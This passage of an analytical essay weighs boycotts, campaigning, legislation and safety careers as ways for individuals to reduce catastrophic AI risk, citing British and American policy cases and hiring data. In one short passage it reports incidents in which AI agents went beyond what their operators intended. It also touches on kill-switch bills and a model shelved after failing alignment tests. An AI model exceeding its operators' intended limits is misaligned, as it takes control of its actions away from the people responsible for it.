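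If the boycott made Brockman 10 percentage points more likely to withhold his $25 million, it kept an expected $2.5 million out of the fund, or about $3.60 for each of the 700,000 pledges. That is far less than a year's subscription, but the fund's budget for fighting regulation is only tens of millions of dollars, compared with OpenAI's $50 billion. A dollar withheld from the fund may therefore do much more good than a dollar withheld from OpenAI, unless another donor replaces it. Leading the Future has other rich backers, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI also remains active in politics, as Yildirim reports that it is supporting a new group to fend off bans on data centres.

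### Moving to a rival

Most of the advice during the boycott was to switch to Claude. This keeps the subscription money within the small group of frontier developers, so the effect on catastrophic risk depends on how the two companies compare:

effect of switching = effect of quitting × (1 − h),

where h is the danger that a dollar creates at the new company divided by the danger it creates at the old one. If the new company is just as dangerous, h is 1 and switching achieves nothing. In an earlier example, quitting lowered the chance of catastrophe by one in 20 billion once investors had replaced most of the lost revenue. If the rival is 10 percent safer per dollar, switching lowers it by one in 200 billion. If the rival is 20 percent more dangerous, perhaps because it is better at turning money into capable models, switching raises the risk by one in 100 billion.

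Nobody knows h for any pair of developers. Anthropic has a reputation for caution, but its employees don't describe its products as safe in the long run. Marcus (2026), in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Hubinger believes Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe.

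The strongest reason to switch chatbots is that it makes caution less expensive for the company that gains customers. Anthropic risked a contract worth up to $200 million by refusing the Pentagon's terms. About 830,000 new customers paying $240 each for a year would make up for that, and other companies could see that accepting limits need not ruin them. The lesson is less clear because customers also came for a better chatbot, and the limits concerned surveillance and weapons. Customers might reward a company less for delaying a dangerous model, since they would have to accept a worse product.

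Alberto also sees a benefit in a more competitive market, because one company is less likely to control AI. But more competition could just as easily increase catastrophic risk. Closely matched companies have more reason to skip safety tests than a company with a comfortable lead, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe this kind of competitive pressure as one of four sources of catastrophe. A boycott that strengthens the second-placed company may narrow the gap and speed up both companies.

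Marcus avoids the problem of rivals by proposing that people boycott all generative AI until developers can make it trustworthy. He doubts that AI will wipe out humanity but fears catastrophes such as AI-designed pathogens and attacks on infrastructure. He answers the objection that China would carry on by saying that the United States should make a deal with China. Customers can't negotiate that deal by boycotting, so his proposal, like every other route to a global slowdown, depends on governments reaching an agreement.

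It also asks much more of people than changing apps. At an event in October 2026, Cyrus Beschloss, the head of the data marketplace Verb, said that people who call themselves anti-AI still use it, and predicted a "crossroads" if they ever had to choose between closing data centres and keeping ChatGPT. TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* (2026), which reports the remark, cites no survey of what they would choose and points out that Verb sells data for AI training. But separate polling supports his first point. TechSpot cites a June survey in which 49 percent of American adults used chatbots, up from 33 percent two years earlier. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) found in September that opinions of AI had become much less favourable since December, while a majority of Americans said they used it at least once a day.

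People can use a product they want the government to regulate without being hypocrites, just as supporters of a carbon tax can drive. But their continued use limits what a boycott can do. According to Apptopia, half of occasional AI app users stop in any given month, while hardly any of the most frequent users do. Casual users are therefore the easiest to recruit to a boycott, but they are also the least likely to be paying. Losing frequent users would hurt a developer more, but many of them rely on AI at work, where their employer decides whether to cancel.

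## Case records: what public campaigns and elections have changed in AI policy

People who boycott, march or write to politicians about AI mostly hope that governments will eventually act. Campaigners have pressed for AI laws in Britain and the United States for several years, so we can compare what they asked for with what they got. Case records show the order of events and often suggest a cause, but they cannot show what would have happened without the campaigns.

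There is good evidence that a campaign caused a law if it asked for one before ministers showed any interest, and better evidence if the law contains something nobody else wanted. The evidence is weaker if an accident or scandal around the same time would have pushed any government to act. Records also tend to make campaigning look more effective than it is, because people write far more about the campaigns that succeeded.

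### The Big Ask

British campaigners often treat the Big Ask as their model. Friends of the Earth launched it in May 2005 to win a law requiring the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions. No country had such a law at the time. lgonza and a co-author recount the campaign's history in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and more than 100 organisations joined the coalition. 412 MPs, or 64 percent of the House of Commons, signed an early day motion, which lets MPs show support but is rarely debated. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch, which became the Climate Change Act in November 2008.

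The order of events suggests that the campaign had an effect, since it asked for something new and then got it. But the government had other reasons to act. Weeks before the announcement, the Treasury published the Stern Review, which argued that unchecked climate change would cost far more than preventing it. The Conservatives, under David Cameron, were also competing with Labour for voters who cared about the environment. Britain would probably have passed some climate law eventually, and the letters may have made it earlier or stricter.

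If the campaign raised the chance of the Act passing by 20 percentage points, each of the 200,000 letter writers raised it by an average of one in a million. In the middle case, a letter to an undecided state legislator had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the law. A much lower figure makes sense for the Big Ask, because about 300 people wrote to the average MP and many of those MPs needed no persuading.

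### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI relies more on its own staff than on letter writers. They ask to meet individual lawmakers, explain why they think superintelligence could cause human extinction, and invite each lawmaker to sign a public statement. The statement describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. MPs and aides who saw an early version said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

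By May 5, 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three advisers did this work, starting with no contacts in Parliament. Nearly half of the lawmakers they briefed signed. That rate may not hold for the rest of Parliament, since lawmakers who agree to a meeting about AI are probably more open to the message than those who don't.

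These figures come from ControlAI, and lgonza and a co-author, who evaluated them, are not independent of it. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and has some ControlAI staff among its founders. They disclose this and say that ControlAI was able to comment on their draft. They conclude that giving ControlAI more money is probably among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. They also chose the eight earlier campaigns they compared it with. Counting ControlAI itself, four of the campaigns are similar enough to be useful here.

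| Campaign | Lawmakers | Period | Lawmakers per year | What they supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Ask, from 2005 | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | An early day motion for a climate law |
| ControlAI, from 2024 | 125 | 16 months | 94 | A statement on regulating AI |
| People's Pledge, from 2011 | 87 | 12 months | 87 | A referendum on EU membership |
| Zero Hour, from 2020 | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | A climate and nature bill |

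ControlAI's rate depends on the start date used. The sixteen months begin in December 2024, but García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first briefings were in September 2024. Counting from September gives about 75 lawmakers a year, which is still fast for a small team with an unfamiliar subject but slower than the People's Pledge.

García Martínez, who gave most of these briefings, also says support spread faster and faster once 40 or 50 lawmakers had signed, but the totals don't show this. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, reports more than 110 signatories by the end of January 2026, so fewer than 15 more signed over the next three months, a slower pace than the earlier average. The campaign may have run out of lawmakers who were easy to persuade, or its staff may have turned to other work.

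Signing also commits a lawmaker to very little. Luciana Berger, the member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed (2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*) that success would mean both official recognition of the threat and serious investment in Britain's own AI industry. Many supporters of a pause would oppose that investment.

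### Briefings and emails

ControlAI's British subscribers also sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians. lgonza and the co-author credit the emails with only 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Briefings produced about one signature for every two held.

The difference is much smaller when measured in hours of work. Three advisers working full time for sixteen months put in about 7,700 hours, or roughly 65 for each signature that the emails did not produce. If an email takes five minutes with ControlAI's online tool, 10,000 emails take about 830 hours, or 80 to 170 per signature. At two minutes each, the emails produced at least as many signatures per hour as the advisers did. The advisers also spent some of their time on debates and draft laws, so this comparison slightly understates what they achieved per hour.

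The estimate of 5 to 10 signatures covers only direct effects. García Martínez thinks the emails made MPs more conscious of the problem at a time when meetings were becoming easier to get. If so, constituents' emails also contributed to some of the signatures that followed a briefing. But an MP who signed after receiving emails may also have heard from a colleague. Unlike the calls in Bergan's Michigan study, the emails did not go to randomly chosen MPs, so the true number could be well outside the range.

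The volume of mail can also give the wrong impression of how many people are worried. According to Andrea, about 30,000 people in Britain and the United States sent about 160,000 messages through ControlAI's tools, an average of more than five each.

An ordinary person usually can't give a professional briefing, but they can ask their own MP for a meeting, which is closer to what the advisers did than sending an email. The advisers' success rate is only weak evidence for what a constituent would achieve, because the advisers had practised on more than 100 lawmakers and could answer difficult questions. But a constituent has the advantage of a vote in the district.

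### What Parliament and ministers did

The House of Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026. On January 8, one peer urged the government to recognise the threat of extinction, prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and seek an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). These are ControlAI's positions, but the peer had first spoken on the subject in their twenties, so the campaign may have found an ally without changing anyone's mind.

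In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, with 11 MPs from three parties as co-sponsors. The amendment would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft it, and ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* suggests the proposal could have put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time.

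On September 8, Sobel introduced a much stronger proposal, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence and give the state powers to monitor AI development. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, ControlAI wrote the bill, offenders could go to prison, and the government would have to seek a worldwide ban. Three days after the bill was introduced, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement.

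Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reports that the government refused to back the ban. Backbench bills very rarely become law without government support. Ministers also rejected the kill switch, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

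The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then told an audience at the Labour Party conference that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacks the electricity and data centres to build it and that copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier model there. A lawyer interviewed in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought the copyright claim overstated the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but the law does not forbid training itself.

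On October 19, the government tabled its own AI amendment to the same cybersecurity bill. *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* (Telecompaper) describes it as a way to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them, with the details left to later regulations. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) criticises it as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and punish those that refuse. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) reports that the Commons scheduled its first main-chamber debate on the subject for November 19, with Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, opening it.

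On November 30, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also commits him to seeking an international "Manchester Compact" on AI safety through the G20. His proposed principles include human control of AI, openness about risks and independent checks on developers, but not a ban.

This sequence is fairly good evidence that the campaign contributed. The signatories had asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency, and Sobel had tried to add AI powers to the same bill before the government did. But the behavior of AI agents had also given ministers separate reasons to act. On September 7, the day before Sobel introduced the ban, Narayan (2026, *Artificial intelligence update*) told Parliament about several incidents over the summer in which agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. *UK govt won't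 back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported the next day that the government was already exploring narrower measures.

Burnham's announcement cites the AI Security Institute, conversations with the heads of AI companies, and a cyberattack on a government department that seemed to involve AI. It does not mention campaigners. Politicians have little reason to admit that a pressure group influenced them, so the omission is only weak evidence that the campaign had no effect. A reasonable guess is that the incidents created demand for a response and the campaign made the response somewhat stronger, because sympathetic MPs and draft laws were ready when the news broke.

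The campaign also focused on people who do not make government policy. lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one between ministers and ControlAI. Backbenchers can embarrass a government and propose amendments, but a minister can reject every amendment while the government keeps its majority.

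### American state laws

Most frontier developers are based outside Britain. American states can regulate them more directly than Britain can, especially California, where several have their headquarters. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan and keep the ability to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm.

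The bill had a visible public campaign behind it. Encode Justice, a youth organisation, co-sponsored the bill, and Hollywood actors and employees of AI companies signed letters in support. Polls commissioned by a group that favoured the bill found that most Californians supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed it, as did several prominent Democrats in Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings.

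Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also written by state senator Scott Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who warn of dangers. It does not require developers to be able to shut their models down. During that year, experts appointed by Newsom had recommended rules based on disclosure, and Anthropic had endorsed the new bill. The fight over SB 1047 probably made it harder for Newsom to do nothing, but experts and companies had more influence over the law's contents.

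New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. More than 150 parents had written to ask her to sign it unchanged. In both states, supporters outside government helped pass a law but could not protect its stricter parts from the governor's veto power.

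Meanwhile, members of Congress tried to stop states from passing such laws. In May 2025, the House approved a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI regulation. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Opponents of the ban included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, child safety groups, and musicians who feared losing protection against AI imitations of their voices.

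The margin overstates the opposition's strength. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the ban's main advocate in the Senate, then withdrew from it. By the time of the vote the ban was bound to fail, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Calls from the public may have helped make senators nervous, but the state officials who stood to lose their powers had more at stake and much better access.

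Future of Life Institute's *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025) describes a new attempt to pass the ban less than five months after this victory. Congress left the ban out of that year's defence bill, but in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Campaigners who block a bad bill therefore need to keep enough supporters to block later attempts.

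### September 2026 in Congress

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had quit Anthropic after four months, giving up his shares so that he could warn the public. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before 2030. Several current employees publicly agreed with him. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that within three days dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI.

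Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, drafted a letter asking House Speaker Mike Johnson to recall the House immediately and keep it in session until members agreed on bipartisan safeguards, Axios reported. Others promoted specific proposals.

| Proposal | Leading supporters | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Require AI systems to have a way for humans to slow them or shut them down |
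| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan (Democrat), Jay Obernolte (Republican) | Create national rules for developing and releasing new models |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence |
| Select committee on AI | Ruben Gallego (Democrat) | Give one committee, with members from both parties, the job of dealing with AI |

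The proposed ban would carry a prison sentence of up to 20 years, similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

Coxon did not create most of these proposals. Lieu and Moran had introduced their bill by the end of July. On the day Coxon went public, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) was already describing the plans for a ban. His resignation gave politicians a reason to talk about bills they or their colleagues already had ready, much as the summer's incidents did in Britain.

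The leadership hardly changed its position. The House had only four working days left before a recess of about six weeks, and Johnson planned to spend some of those days on a bill about data centres and electricity costs. One senior Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

None of the proposals in the table appears to have become law by early December. On November 19, Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) was still arguing that Congress should not pass the ban. Its main objection is that AI systems already in use, as the sponsors describe them, have the traits the bill would outlaw.

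Coxon held no decision-making post, so he fits the definition of an ordinary individual, but his warning made news because of where he had worked. Someone outside the industry could post the same sentence without any member of Congress noticing. The politicians Solender quotes talk about the danger, the industry's own wish for rules and their opponents' inaction, but none of them mentions calls from constituents.

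People did have an easy way to call through 5 Calls, a nonprofit that writes scripts for contacting Congress. Its script *Demand Federal Regulation of AI* lets callers choose up to three requests from a list of six. The list includes the superintelligence ban and the kill switch bill, but also data centres' use of water and the Trump administration's dealings with China. Congressional staff sort calls by topic and position, so a caller who names one bill and says how the member should vote leaves a clearer record than someone who raises three different concerns.

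### The midterm elections

Many Democrats said in September that they would deal with AI in 2027 if they won a majority. The industry had prepared for the election much earlier. García Martínez cites a plan by Silicon Valley companies and investors to mobilise up to $200 million through two super PACs to unseat politicians who did not seem supportive enough of AI development, a strategy the cryptocurrency industry had used before. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Some of the largest sums for regulation therefore also came from a frontier developer, and small donors provided little of the money that made headlines on either side.

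Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale describes AI as a newly prominent issue on which candidates of both parties campaigned. The candidates talked about lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. But Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

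The two accounts differ mainly in what they mean by an issue mattering. Candidates can talk about a subject throughout a campaign without changing how anyone votes. The October poll, in which AI came far behind the economy as a voting issue, fits Transformer's view better. The topics WilmerHale lists also fit that view better, since a voter angry about an electricity bill may have no opinion about superintelligence.

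Transformer also found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and that groups favouring safety did well. This is weak evidence about voters, because in a landslide any group that backed more of the winning party's candidates would look successful, even if nobody had heard of its cause. The results may still influence politicians. The crypto strategy works by frightening legislators it never targets, and legislators who think AI money failed in 2026 may fear it less in 2028.

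AI may have been the deciding issue in some local elections, where one vote is most likely to change the result because few people take part. But local votes are often about whether a company may build a data centre nearby. Blocking one may protect the town's water or electricity supply, but the company may build elsewhere, so it does little to reduce catastrophic risk unless many places do the same.

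WilmerHale expects the new Congress to put AI at the top of its agenda, hold hearings and issue subpoenas. Transformer thinks strong legislation has become much more likely, but President Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which would require many Republican votes. Trump has dismissed the warnings about AI as a "conspiracy", according to 5 Calls, and argues that guardrails would make the United States lose its race with China.

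Republican support is therefore valuable, but campaigning could reduce it by widening the gap that has opened between liberals and conservatives since 2023. The 5 Calls page is on a site that also asks people to help impeach Trump's defence secretary and abolish the immigration agency ICE, so it will mostly recruit Democrats. If Republican offices hear about AI mainly from callers who would never vote for them, their staff may come to see the issue as another Democratic cause.

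Support that depends on one party can shrink when that party loses an election. In Britain, the Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs at its peak, but 49 after the Conservatives' heavy defeat in 2024. ControlAI recruited from every large party with the same message. García Martínez found that a lawmaker's personal background, such as having a child who works in technology, affected the meetings more than their party did.

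American politics may not allow as much agreement, but the kill switch bill and the FRONTIER Act each have a leading supporter from each party, while the ban's two main sponsors are both on the left. A conservative voter who asks a Republican representative to support one of the bipartisan bills is probably doing something few other callers can. Nobody has tested this in an experiment. The bipartisan bills are also weaker than the ban, so they may be more likely to pass but reduce risk less.

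## Labour market evidence: taking a safety job, changing an employer or resigning

The nonprofit 80,000 Hours regards career choice as most people's biggest opportunity to make a difference, mainly because of how much time people spend at work. A full-time job takes about 2,000 hours a year, or 80,000 hours over 40 years, which is where the organisation gets its name. Someone who campaigns for one hour a week contributes about 50 hours a year, one-fortieth as much as a full-time worker. A job can also bring training, colleagues and access to decision-makers. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the organisation, thinks the choice is urgent because people may have only a few years left to influence how AI develops.

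A career advice organisation was always likely to reach this conclusion. The arithmetic is sound, but it does not account for who would otherwise have done the work.

### Replaceability

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same work had this person not taken the job. The counterfactual effect of taking a job is

effect = own output − output of the person otherwise hired + what that person does instead.

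Suppose a research group hires someone who produces 100 units of useful safety work a year, and the runner-up would have produced 90. The effect of the hire depends heavily on where the runner-up goes.

| What happens to the runner-up | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Does unrelated work | 100 − 90 + 0 | 10 |
| Starts a safety group that produces 60 units | 100 − 90 + 60 | 70 |
| Joins a frontier developer and does 30 units of harm | 100 − 90 − 30 | −20 |
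| There is no runner-up, and the post would have stayed empty | 100 − 0 + 0 | 100 |

If the runner-up takes a different safety job, they displace somebody there, who may displace somebody else. The chain ends when someone leaves the field or fills a post that would have stayed empty. Interviews predict performance only moderately well, so the person hired may be no better than the runner-up. Taking the job also does less good on balance if the person gives up something useful to do it, such as campaigning or earning money to donate.

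The replaceability objection is therefore stronger the more good candidates an employer has. Some AI safety employers have many, while others cannot find one.

### Who the field hires

According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022, and about 500 worked on non-technical areas such as policy, up from 100. These counts are rough. The analysis counts 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a commenter who works there said that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerns the governance of very advanced AI. The analysis also misses many Chinese groups.

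If these 1,100 people together lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point over five years, the average share is one in 110,000. Someone whose effect is only a tenth of the average, because a runner-up would have done nearly as well, lowers it by one in 1.1 million. That is about 90 times the effect of the letter to an undecided state legislator in the middle case. But the job takes 10,000 hours over five years, so if the letter takes one hour, it does over 100 times as much per hour. The percentage point is a guess, and one more worker probably adds less than the average. Even so, a career can be a person's largest contribution, because a letter writer soon runs out of undecided legislators.

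The best hiring data come from MATS, a 12-week fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied for the summer of 2026 and 126 received offers, or one in 17. Applicants could choose more than one track, so the figures below overlap.

| Track | Applicants | Offers | Share offered a place |
|---|---|---|---|
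| Empirical research | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2% |

Policy was no easier to enter than technical research. Another 63 people were good enough for a mentor to rank but ended up on the waiting list. If a fellow had turned down a place, MATS could probably have given it to one of them, so most fellows looked fairly replaceable at this stage.

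*Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that about 80 percent of MATS alumni now work in AI safety or security and around 10 percent have co-founded AI safety start-ups. These figures don't show how many would have entered the field anyway, and people who can win a place on such a competitive programme have good prospects without it. Comparing alumni with applicants on the waiting list would help, but MATS does not report where those applicants went.

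MATS reports that in a 2025 survey of its alumni, 32 said the programme had improved their skills, 30 said it had strengthened their résumé, 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 mentioned a mentor's reference. It warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond. Better skills add to what the field can do, while a stronger résumé may only change which candidate gets the job, although it also helps employers recognise good people. Training can also help AI developers go faster. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* lists three early alumni who described their work as AI capabilities, two of whom worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model.

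Research fellowships in the field will probably turn out more than 2,000 people in 2026, nearly twice as many as the whole field employed in 2025. Many will compete for junior posts, while organisations struggle to find experienced researchers to supervise them. An 80,000 Hours writer who has done some hiring describes receiving 500 applications and passing over any that didn't stand out immediately, despite feeling certain that some of those came from people worth interviewing.

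Some other roles are harder to fill. 80,000 Hours reports that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, will give founders of new nonprofits between $200,000 and $2 million without preliminary results, but that finding founders is harder than finding the money. Grantmakers, who decide which projects get funded, are also scarce. Both roles are hard to enter, since a founder needs a convincing account of how the work will reduce risk, and a grantmaker needs to know the field well.

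Much of the remaining work does not require a technical degree.

| Kind of work | Typical tasks | Useful background | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Testing models, finding ways to control them | Programming, mathematics, research; a technical degree usually helps | Many juniors, few people able to lead |
| Policy | Drafting rules, advising officials | Law, government or a relevant specialism; some posts require citizenship | Competitive, with little public data |
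| Communications | Writing, journalism, video | Explaining difficult subjects accurately | Little public data |
| Operations | Finance, hiring, events, training programmes | Management, organisation and people skills | Senior staff hard to find |
| Political | Lobbying, campaigning, organising | Campaigns, legislative offices, public relations | Few posts, but the number is growing |

Avital, a writer for 80,000 Hours, assumed that AI safety had no place for someone without technical skills and studied medieval history instead. Avital later learned that safety organisations also needed people to hire staff, raise money and explain the research. People with technical training sometimes move into these jobs because they think the need is greater there.

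Political work may be the most neglected. Dickens, who reviewed the field for the think tank Rethink Priorities, cites Jason Green-Lowe's estimate from LinkedIn profiles that there are three governance researchers for every advocate. Green-Lowe ran an advocacy group, so he had an interest in the answer. Dickens argues that research reduces risk only when governments or companies adopt its recommendations, and that most research takes too long to pay off if advanced AI is near. He has no background in policy and spent three months on the whole review, but his point about adoption is hard to dispute.

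A neglected field may have few vacancies. Green-Lowe's group, the Center for AI Policy, closed in 2025 after running short of money. Where donors fund few posts, another applicant may add little, but a volunteer who does work nobody would have funded doesn't displace another candidate.

### Whether there is time to retrain

An adviser at 80,000 Hours who has spoken with hundreds of people entering AI safety thinks many could switch within three months by reading, trying small projects, meeting people and applying. That estimate is based on people who succeeded, and someone with rent to pay or children to look after may need much longer. It also covers only starting work in the field, and leading a research team takes years of experience.

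How much retraining makes sense depends on how long people have before AI becomes too powerful to influence. Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, expects superintelligence in two to three years, while the philosopher Toby Ord thinks transformative AI, meaning AI that radically changes society, is likely a decade away. If the deadline is equally likely to be 2.5 or 10 years away, a three-month course leaves an average of 6 years of work (2.25 or 9.75), and a two-year degree leaves an average of 4.25 (0.5 or 8). The degree is worthwhile only if it makes the person at least 41 percent more productive than the course would, since 6 ÷ 4.25 ≈ 1.41.

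For some jobs it will, because an employer may not hire someone without it. But the calculation counts every year equally, and a year of work just before a dangerous system appears could matter more than one much earlier. Todd points out that a new graduate and a senior official have very different influence today, so they need not plan for the same date. The official should probably act now, while the graduate has more reason to learn.

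AI is also changing which skills are worth learning. Anthropic says Claude writes 80 percent of the company's code. According to 80,000 Hours, some leading researchers put the chance that AI begins to automate AI research at 10 percent for 2026 and 60 percent by the end of 2028. Safety research uses much the same skills, so if a newcomer can only run standard experiments, the next-best alternative to hiring them may soon be an AI.

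People who can choose the right experiment or spot a flaw in the result may become more valuable for a while, since they can direct many AI agents at once. Irving expects a difficult change once models are more intelligent than their supervisors, because humans will no longer reliably know whether the work is good. AI would then be doing most safety research, and people would lack strong grounds to trust it. Political work will probably take longer to automate, if only because legislators want to know what voters and colleagues think, but this is a guess. It is more likely to be right about jobs that depend on personal trust than about writing policy papers.

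### Influence from inside a frontier developer

Safety researchers also disagree about whether to work for the companies that create the risk. The philosopher Carlsmith moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the document that sets out how Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he argues that a frontier developer can do things nobody else can, such as set an example for testing dangerous models, share evidence of danger and support regulation. He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. His decision does not depend on that judgement, because he also thinks a person can do good inside a harmful company.

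Carlsmith takes the objections to working at Anthropic seriously. The company already employs a large share of the people who care about safety, and he accepts that he is adding to the concentration. He may write freely about AI in general but needs the company's approval to publish about his own work there. Colleagues and pay could distort his views, and his presence may lead outsiders to trust the company too much. A commenter asked why he felt comfortable taking shares in Anthropic, when his work might lead him to conclude that a model was unsafe, which could cost him a great deal of money. Carlsmith plans to keep his finances comfortable enough to leave, but admits that some risk remains.

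People working inside an AI company can influence what it releases. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its planned release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Without staff to run the tests and managers willing to act on the results, OpenAI would probably have released it. But the company made the decision alone, and no outsider could have forced it to shelve the model.

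On October 8, 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, told safety-minded staff at AI companies that it was time to leave. He concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but argues that their work is failing to slow a dangerous race, partly because it can conflict with the companies' aim of making the next model easier to release (Bengio, 2026). He wants them to join organisations such as LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero. Bengio has an interest in recruiting these staff, but he also writes from experience, having spent years telling himself that the dangers were remote so that he could keep doing work he loved.

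In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026), who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and worked there from 2024 to 2026, describes how the same kind of reasoning can affect a whole company. Employees who believe that Anthropic will do more good than its competitors have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. According to Zarkesh, the company went from doubting whether it should make models more capable at all, to staying near the frontier without speeding it up, to regarding progress at the frontier as desirable. This is only one former employee's account, but it identifies a weakness in Carlsmith's argument, which is that almost any step forward can look responsible to employees who judge each decision by whether it helps the safest company stay ahead.

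Replaceability can be a reason to stay or to leave. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes former colleagues who fear that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped. Suppose a safety researcher produces 100 units of safety work inside a company and a replacement would produce 70, so leaving reduces the company's safety work by 30. If the researcher produces 60 at an outside evaluator that could not otherwise have filled the post, moving gains 30 overall. If the evaluator would otherwise have hired someone who produces 50, and that person now does unrelated work, the move adds only 10 there and loses 20 overall.

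Benton moved from Anthropic's safety team to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. His reasons concern politics more than personal output. He doubts that governments will find the will to slow AI down while "the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies", and he wants to show that independent checks are possible. The move makes sense for someone who knows a developer from the inside. It is less clear that every safety researcher should do the same, since an evaluator has little to check if the company's own staff don't run tests, keep records and grant access.

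Deciding whether to work at an AI company is hardest for safety staff. The case for working there is weaker for someone who would build more capable models or sell them, because doing the job well adds to the danger and the job may carry no influence over safety. By the same formula, however, the harm from taking the job is limited if the company would otherwise hire somebody almost as good. Turning it down would then slow the company only slightly, but the person could spend 2,000 hours a year on something better.

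### What resignations have changed

People who leave an AI company don't necessarily slow the industry. In 2021, researchers who had quarrelled with OpenAI's leadership founded Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI, left the company. OpenAI disbanded the team and carried on releasing models. Leike complained publicly that safety had taken second place to products, then joined Anthropic. Sutskever co-founded another company to build superintelligence.

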